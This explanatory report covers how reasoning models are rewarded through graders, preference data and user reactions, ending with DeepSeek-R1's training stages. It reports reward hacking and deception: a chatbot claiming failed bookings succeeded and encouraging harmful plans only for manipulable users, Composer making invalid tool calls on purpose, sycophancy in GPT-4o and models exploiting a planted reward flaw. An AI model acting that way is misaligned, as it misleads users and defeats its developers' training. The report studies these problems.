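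### Training hidden thinking

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), from Meta and two American universities, applied DPO to thoughts that no judge ever reads. One round works like this:

1. The researchers instruct the model to write its thoughts and then its response. In one version, the thoughts must include a draft and an evaluation of it.
2. The model writes eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions.
3. A program cuts off the thoughts and passes the responses to a judge model, which scores them.
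4. The best and worst responses form a pair, and the program puts their thoughts back.
5. DPO trains the model on the full texts.

The researchers say they hid the thoughts from the judge because no existing judge could evaluate them, and because the aim was a better response, which they preferred to reward directly.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to four rounds and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without thoughts. Both tests in the table measure how often a GPT-4 model preferred a trained model's response over a reference answer.

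| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| Before training, told to write thoughts first | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Trained without thoughts | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Trained with thoughts | 52.5% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the preference training, and the thoughts added about four points. The AlpacaEval score was 52.5% after the third round but 50.8% after the fourth, which reduced the advantage from thoughts to 2.4 points. Before training, the thoughts made the model worse, so it did learn to use them better, even though nobody scored them.

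The thoughts also got shorter, by 61% with a general instruction and by 30% with an instruction that asked for a draft. The models got worse at maths after training. When the researchers told them to output only a number on GSM8K, accuracy was 69.7% before training, 51.3% after training without thoughts, and even lower after training with thoughts. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved maths.

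One of the paper's examples shows how this reward can encourage a model to add to an answer that is already correct. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, the trained model drafts the right answer, the Chihuahua, in its thoughts, and then suggests adding "interesting facts or tidbits" to make the response more engaging. The final response gives an average height of 6 to 9 inches and says exceptional dogs can reach "a mere 10 inches", even though that is taller than the average.

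Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, replaced DPO with full reinforcement learning. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, the model writes a long trace and an answer, and a reward model trained on preferences scores only the answer. They first fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's real traces aren't available, so they asked it to write a simulated one before each response. They then ran GRPO on 7,500 requests from real conversations. They also tried GRPO without the fine-tuning.

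Each model had a counterpart trained the same way but without traces. Across three chat tests, the models with traces scored 3 to 8 points higher on average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most, scoring 44.0 with traces and 35.8 without. Models trained only on maths did badly on the same tests, so models don't seem to learn this kind of planning from a checker's reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model's traces tended to outline an answer section by section. Afterwards, the model more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped ideas into themes and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. In the runs that skipped fine-tuning, traces grew longer as training went on, the opposite of what happened in *Thinking LLMs*. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't by itself determine whether traces get longer or shorter.

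Language models did most of the judging in this study too. In a blind comparison, people preferred the model with traces to the matching model without them on 31 of 50 requests (62%). Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

The choice of reward model mattered a great deal. A Llama model with traces averaged 14.8 on the chat tests when trained with a weak reward model and 39.0 with a strong one. With the strongest reward model that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, the same model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.1 to 47.7, although they write that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat.

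They also planted a flaw in the reward, a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of answers from the model with traces and 19% of answers from the model without them. By step 100, both had reached about 95%. With the ordinary reward, the model without traces added more bullet points, while the model with traces showed larger increases in self-praise and in closing offers designed to keep the user talking. Thinking before answering seems to help a model find what the reward model scores too highly, as well as what users need.

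### Graders with written criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly replace both the rater and the reward model with a grader, a language model that scores an output against written instructions. The instructions can list general qualities, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, or criteria specific to one request. Specific criteria are easier to check, and they also allow a grader to assess whether the trace covers what matters, although developers disagree about whether to grade traces at all.

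Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, built such a score from ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o reads a question with its preferred and rejected answers and infers what the better answer took into account. It turns this into a checklist of about five items, such as testing the assumptions in the user's question. During training, a Qwen model rates the trace on each item, from 2 for "very poor" to 10 for "excellent". With *s* for the average rating, the raw checklist score is:

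$$r_{\text{check}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-6}{4}\right)$$

An adequate trace, with an average of 6, gets nothing, and neither does a worse one.

Good traces tend to come with good answers, so adding this score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. The team therefore subtracts the part that the answer's own score predicts:

$$r_{\text{surplus}} = \max(0,\; r_{\text{check}} - \alpha\, r_{\text{answer}})$$

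Here *r*_answer is a reward model's score for the final answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is a running average of the ratio between the two scores. The total reward is 0.9 times the answer score, plus 0.1 for correct formatting, plus 0.05 times the surplus. If a trace averages 9, its answer scores 0.6 and α is 0.8, then the checklist score is 0.75 and the surplus is 0.27, which adds 0.0135 to the total reward.

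That bonus is tiny, but GRPO can magnify it when the answers in a group have the same score, as it does with small length penalties. Suppose a group contains Trace A and three copies of Trace B, all with the same answer score, and the checklist has an item on what the £2 pays for. Only Trace A gets the bonus, because Trace B never uses the price, and Trace A's advantage is +1.73. In practice, small differences in the answers' wording also affect the reward. The bonus of 0.0135 equals 1.4 points on the reward model's original scale, which runs from −25 to 70, so it matters mainly when the answers score almost the same.

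The team used DAPO to train five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each with and without the checklist. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions' answers on 480 questions from three test sets. The checklist version won more often than it lost, by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points depending on the model. Subtracting the predictable part also helped, since the full method beat the raw checklist score on all five models.

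These gains are uncertain. For two of the five models, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, and for the other three its lower end is below 2 points. But all five estimates are positive, and on one test set Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the checklist version of every model.

Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen model they tracked wrote longer outputs during training, while its final answers in a separate test stayed about the same length, so the growth was probably in the trace. In one of their examples, about problems in education, the trace gains a numbered plan to identify categories, give examples and "ensure the answer is comprehensive", and the answer becomes more detailed. But scoring with a checklist of things to consider can reward a trace for listing considerations, and comparing final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is any sounder.

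### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Many graders write out reasons before their verdict, and developers usually train them to match human raters' verdicts. Like Trace B, a grader can then reach the right result through bad reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens.

The team started from a collection in which human experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and the team kept cases with three to seven reasons. The grader under test lists its five main reasons before it decides, and another language model matches them with the human reasons, using each at most once. The grader's "rationale consistency" is the average share of human reasons that it recovers.

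In one case, a user asks for advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the same answer as the experts. o3 identified that the other answer broke the limit and never named the app, and it gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and favored the emoji and the "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length.

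The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. The human explanations are incomplete, so a grader can lose marks for giving a valid reason that no expert wrote down. The o3-mini case is still a clear failure, and anyone who looked only at the two models' verdicts would miss the gap between them.

Rewarding only the verdict made the grader's reasons worse. When the team trained a Qwen grader with 30 billion weights this way, using GRPO, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons in which the grader praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The team then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the grader's reasons matched the human ones, so a right verdict with no matching reason got no reward. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and the one-sided praise almost disappeared.

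The combined reward also made the verdicts more accurate. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the grader's accuracy was 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward alone. A chat model trained with the combined-reward grader scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only grader. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the grader began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

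The reasons here come from the grader, not from the model it trains. The method is also expensive because people must write explanations, and Wang and colleagues doubt that current models can write them instead. On creative writing, which a different group of people annotated, rationale consistency barely rose, from 0.24 to 0.25, but with the verdict reward alone it fell to 0.17.

### What raters and reward models overrate

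Researchers have measured several traits that raise scores without making an answer better. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied confidence by instructing models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Separate groups of people then rated the quality of the answers, marked errors and rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, but Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise the ratings or good answers could simply sound more assertive.

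Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated one trait of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or arranged as a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The team compared the choices of reward models and graders with the majority choice of three people, and counted the traits in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data.

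*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studied agreement with the user through prompts in which the user states something false. It sampled 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models.

| Trait | Measurement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Models favour the padded version | 60.1% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Lists | Models favour the version with a list | 89.5% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
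| Lists | Raters in the training data choose the only answer with a list | 65.5% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Confidence | Correlation between rated assertiveness and rated quality | 0.68 | Hosking and colleagues |
| Agreement | Graders favour the flattering version | 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Agreement | Agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections | 30–40% of prompts | *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* |

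People share some of these biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. But the models' biases are often stronger. In the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiments, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs across all five traits. The gap was largest for vague answers and jargon, and smallest for lists, which people also liked.

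The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain how a mild preference becomes a strong habit. If raters choose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and nothing else separates the answers, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Each answer with a list then gets 0.64 points more than the same answer without one. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize its reward, which pushes it towards using a list every time rather than 65.5% of the time.

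A similar calculation applies to agreement. If a model agrees with a mistaken user in a share *q* of its replies, the first small step of training changes that share in proportion to:

$$q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The bracket is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting replies, which is the difference the sycophancy study measured. Training therefore pushes the model towards agreement on the 30–40% of prompts where this difference is positive, and away from agreement where it is negative. The push is strongest when the model agrees about half the time.

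Developers can correct for these biases when they know about them. *Thinking LLMs* subtracted a length penalty from the judge's scores, because without it, responses from the model trained without thoughts grew about 15% longer in a single round. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a reward model on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering version always lost, but its disagreement with people only fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

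## Using the reactions of users as a reward

Once a model is in a product, its users react to its answers, and the developer gets these judgements for free. A user approval signal is any such reaction used in training. Unlike paid raters' comparisons, these signals come from people with real tasks, but most of them record the user's first impression of an answer. With a reasoning model, the resulting reward also applies to the reasoning trace, which the user probably hasn't read.

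### What a product can record

| Signal | What it measures | Who tends to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | Whether an answer moved the user enough to click | A small minority of users |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user likes better on a first reading | Users whom the product asks, and people testing models |
| Request to regenerate | That the user wanted another answer, but not why | Dissatisfied users and curious ones |
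| Edit to the output | Which parts the user couldn't use as they were | People who put the text or code to work |
| Accepted code | Whether a suggestion looked worth keeping | Every programmer who sees a suggestion |
| Follow-up complaint | A problem that the user noticed | Mostly users in longer conversations |

Users give some of these signals deliberately and others simply by using the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes an autocomplete model for programmers that handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion it shows produces feedback, because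 the user either accepts it or doesn't.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested even less direct signals, including whether the user replied. Favouring responses likely to get a reply produced more controversial messages than any other signal in the study, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. A signal that combined the joy and length of the user's reply cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

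### Reading approval into the next message

Since most users never click a feedback button, researchers also use language models to look for approval in the user's next message. The labels depend heavily on the instructions these models are given. For example, "Okay, next question" gets a neutral 3 on the five-point scale in *WildReward* (2026), but the grader may raise that to 4 if it judges the response good or lower it to 1 if it judges it poor, so that the label reflects the grader's opinion instead of the user's. The instructions in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) list "okay" and moving on to the next stage as typical of positive feedback. In Meta's data, the same reaction would count as a 0 because it came without a heart.

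Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, measured how noisy such labels are. They marked every user message after the first in 109 public conversations as feedback or not. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, mostly negative. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

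Another problem with praise is that users tended to give it when the model went along with inappropriate requests, as Liu and colleagues found. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the two sets of conversations, many of the praised responses were to users trying to talk the model out of its safety rules.

Training on these labels gave mixed results. One method, KTO, raises the probability of responses that users liked and lowers that of responses they disliked, without needing two answers to the same question. With one of the two sets of conversations, KTO left the small model Vicuna-7B at 6.09 on an easy chat test and lowered its score on a harder one from 26.0 to 21.3. A second small model, Mistral-7B, improved on the easy test with both sets.

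The team also used the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the disliked responses, either from scratch or using the complaint, and the small models learned to imitate the rewrites. On the second set of conversations, using the complaints raised Vicuna's score on the easy test from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on the hard test from 28.0 to 23.4. Complaints may teach a model to guess what users want but don't say, which helps little when a request is already precise.

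*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) had more success with a similar idea. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rewrites guided by users' follow-ups raised its average on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the training conversations were all about maths. The tests have known answers, so the gain can't come from a more pleasing tone. Users who complain about a maths answer are often pointing out a definite mistake, which may explain the better result.

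### What the data terms allow

A company needs permission to train on a conversation, and a user can give it by clicking a feedback button. The terms in force in August 2026 at the three largest American developers all treat feedback differently from ordinary chats.

ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they then rate a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for personal accounts. After a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may use it for training.

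Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google doesn't train on the future chats of people who turn off the Keep Activity setting, unless they send feedback. If they do, Google collects the feedback, the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google keeps it, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years.

Business customers get more protection. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, and feedback from its programming interface isn't shared unless an account owner enables sharing. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default either, but it may use chats they rate, so it lets owners of team accounts disable the rating button. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers its notebook product, exempts business and school accounts from training even when a user clicks thumbs up or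 thumbs down.

These terms state what the companies may do, but not how they turn a click into a reward. Google's notice lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects, so Google may store reasoning traces along with the chats. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages don't mention traces.

### From a heart to a reward

Meta's study gives the fullest public account of what can happen after the click. Han and colleagues worked as follows:

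1. They chose the heart over other signals, partly because of its link with return visits. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.
2. They collected a million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and labelled them 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. They oversampled the hearts to make up 10% of the data.
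3. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to predict the label. This is a reward model trained on clicks instead of comparisons.
4. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the selected one. The click predictor was one of three reward models. The others scored helpfulness and safety, and each had its own set of prompts.

A response can get a 0 because it was bad or because nobody reacted, and the second reason must be far more common. The predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely give refusals a heart. The researchers tried to filter out such cases but saw little improvement, so they left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

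They tested three versions of the model on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 1,000 messages | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's headline figure, the 28% increase in hearts, amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. According to the introduction, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but helpfulness fell by 16% in the version with the 28% increase.

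Messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people use hearts to close a conversation. The trained model therefore said goodbye more often, sometimes to users who had just said hello. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the real change in hearts. But the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer is right.

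### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published neither the weight of the new reward nor an experiment that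 isolates its effect, so its statements don't establish the clicks as the sole cause.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the automatic tests, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the testers. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was a weak check on this reward.

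By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. In the second statement, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

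GPT-4o was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* lists gpt-5-main as its successor and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to the reasoning model o3. The episode is still relevant to reasoning models, because their users also react to final answers and can prefer agreeable ones. It provides no evidence about what such a reward does to a reasoning trace, and it does not show whether a model that thinks first would have flattered people more or less. However, in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment with a bonus for the word "absolutely", the models with traces exploited this flaw in the reward sooner.

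### Learning whom to flatter

In November 2024, months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had produced behaviour worse than flattery. Language models played the users, and the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on their reactions over repeated rounds of KTO.

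In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users rate the chatbot poorly when it tells them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and they approve when it encourages them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

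Most real people wouldn't reward that, so the team made only some users "gameable". Even when just 2% were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else normal advice. A small group is enough because the average reward is:

$$J = 0.98\,J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.02\,J_{\text{gameable}}$$

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. Targeting also keeps the damage from showing up in general tests. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

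Filtering the training data only partly worked. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was worse at catching. Mixing in safety data didn't help much either, even at 75% of the training data, though it improved the benchmark scores.

The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some settings are unrealistic, and they chose uses where they expected trouble. Their results show what the training method will do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

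Real users' ratings offer some support for this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them or scripted every message to a partner. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

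Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived doesn't capture that regret. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else as well as a short-term preference.

### Rewarding code that users keep

Programmers have a more practical reason to reject bad output, so their reactions may be a better guide. The makers of Cursor, a coding product since renamed Grok Build, give the clearest account of using these reactions as a reward.

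Their autocomplete model, Tab, has to decide whether to show a suggestion at all. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

So making a suggestion raises the expected reward only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

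The company then applied the idea to Composer, a model that edits whole codebases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the company releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs tests and releases the next version. One cycle takes about five hours. In trials with users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company gives no margins of error for these small gains.

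Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The developers originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Training therefore penalized unsuccessful attempts with valid calls, but not attempts with invalid ones. On tasks where it would probably fail, the model began to make invalid calls on purpose. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

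The second trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The model couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing creates the same incentive to hold back, but its designers intended this and set the threshold.

### Approval for text that users never read

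Composer 1.5 is a documented case of a reasoning model trained on the reactions of its users, who judge its edits and not its thinking. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that the model writes thinking tokens to reason about the user's code and plan its next steps.

Like any other score for the final answer, a thumbs-up also rewards the trace, which users usually see only in summary or not at all. If the trace has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 300, a user who reads only the answer sees about 3% of the text that training makes more likely. The summary in ChatGPT is worded differently from the trace that training reinforces. A click predictor like the one Meta used has the same problem, because it would also score only the answers.

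An answer checker also ignores the trace, but it has the correct answer to compare against. A user who asks for the price of twelve pens usually doesn't know the answer, so they may give Trace D's "£24" a thumbs-up and discover the mistake only when buying the pens. Whether a user keeps suggested code is a stricter test, because a user who runs the code may soon see it fail. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback won't reflect a fault that takes a week to appear.

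Linking a score to a particular step is even harder when tasks are long. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. In such cases, the developers insert a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. They then train the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This method can correct a particular step, but the developers supply the hints, so they must already know what they want to change.

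There is some evidence that approval of answers can change a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots without any traces, then asked a trained therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The reasoning almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice, and the traces nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The researchers read the traces but didn't count how often each pattern occurred, and the model was small and had never learned to write long traces. Composer's developer has published figures on edits, complaints and speed, but none on how the model's thinking changed.

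## How several scores are combined in one training run

Developers usually train a reasoning model on several kinds of score, because they want correct answers, readable traces and replies that people like. These aims can conflict. Developers can add the scores together, make one a condition for another, or train on them at different times.

DeepSeek described how it combined several scores in training R1 in its January 2025 paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that *Nature* published that September. The supplement adds dataset sizes, filters and costs. The table lists the stages in order, with the results after each. R1-Zero was a separate model, but DeepSeek used its traces as the starting material for R1.

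| Stage | Training data | Score | Amount of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Questions with checkable answers | Accuracy, format | 10,400 steps | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | None (copying) | 2–3 passes | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| First reinforcement learning | Questions with checkable answers | Rules, language | No figure given | 74.0% | 55.8% |
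| Second fine-tuning | 804,745 examples | None (copying) | 2–3 passes | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Last reinforcement learning | Checkable questions, then general requests too | Rules, language, two reward models | 1,700 steps | 79.8% | 87.6% |

All this cost about $294,000 in computing, and R1-Zero alone accounted for more than two-thirds of that. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost roughly another $6 million.

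### R1-Zero: right answers in the right tags

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to continue text but had never been through fine-tuning. Its reward was the sum of two rules with equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

If the accuracy and format rules each give a reward of 1, a wrong answer with the right tags scores the same as a right answer without them. This matters only early in training. Once every attempt in a group uses the tags, the format reward cancels out and only accuracy makes a difference.

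The supplement lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek counts as 1.6 passes through the data. This implies about 208,000 distinct questions, more than twice the 88,000 listed in the supplement, so either R1-Zero was also trained on unlisted questions or one of the figures is wrong.

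R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. But its traces were hard to read, and it did poorly on writing and general questions.

### Making the traces readable

DeepSeek didn't turn R1-Zero into R1 by training it further. It had R1-Zero write new traces, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3 Base on an edited selection of them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of questions.
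2. Programs kept the traces that had a right answer and a readable format, and dropped those with repetition or mixed languages.
3. Annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote the others in the same style, and people checked the results.

In the supplement, DeepSeek calls the motive for this "primarily product-driven". Users find traces more engaging when they sound like someone thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek concedes that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes it to its own engineering rather than human-like intelligence. R1's first-person style therefore started with editors, before R1 received any reward.

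The copy did worse at maths than R1-Zero, scoring 59.0% on AIME. Guo and colleagues blame the small fine-tuning set.

Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek kept the rules and added the language reward. To measure the reward's effect, it trained a model with 7 billion weights with and without the reward. Without it, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, their language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower.

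DeepSeek also set GRPO's clipping limit to 10, far above the common 0.2, because a low limit blocks updates for many tokens. This stage added 15 points on AIME but fewer than six on AlpacaEval, so rewarding checkable answers did little to improve R1's chat quality.

### The 804,745 examples

The improved model then generated most of a much larger fine-tuning set through rejection sampling. DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers and dropped those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For new questions whose answers no simple rule could check, DeepSeek instructed V3 to compare the output with a reference answer and consider both the reasoning and the conclusion.

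The set has 395,285 maths examples, 211,129 code examples, about 10,000 each for science and logic, and 177,812 general examples, such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took many of the general examples from V3's own training data. V3 wrote a trace before answering some of them, but not for simple messages such as "hello". DeepSeek wanted these traces to have short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to start by working out the user's needs, including unstated ones.

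The general examples make up 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens, because they average 1,420 tokens while the maths examples average 6,094. If every token counts equally in the loss, this stage still trains the model mostly on maths and code.

DeepSeek again fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3 Base, so the weights from the first round of reinforcement learning didn't carry over to the final model. That round affected the final model only through the traces that passed the filters.

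### Preferences for the last 400 steps

The last stage used two reward models. For the helpfulness model, V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. The safety model was trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The helpfulness model scored only the final answer. Guo and colleagues say this keeps the focus on usefulness to the user and limits interference with the reasoning. The safety model scored both the trace and the answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

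The paper writes the reward for this stage as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The formula describes a mixed batch, in which the reward for each attempt depended on the kind of request. Answers to maths questions got the rule-based reward, while answers to general requests got a format reward and a score from one of the two reward models, depending on which dataset the request came from. Correctness and helpfulness therefore never competed within a single group of attempts. They could still conflict indirectly, because training on both kinds of request changed the same weights.

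DeepSeek used general requests and reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. It had found that longer training on preferences led to reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contest problems. If each step still used 32 questions, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, about a sixth of the 78,000 general requests DeepSeek had collected.

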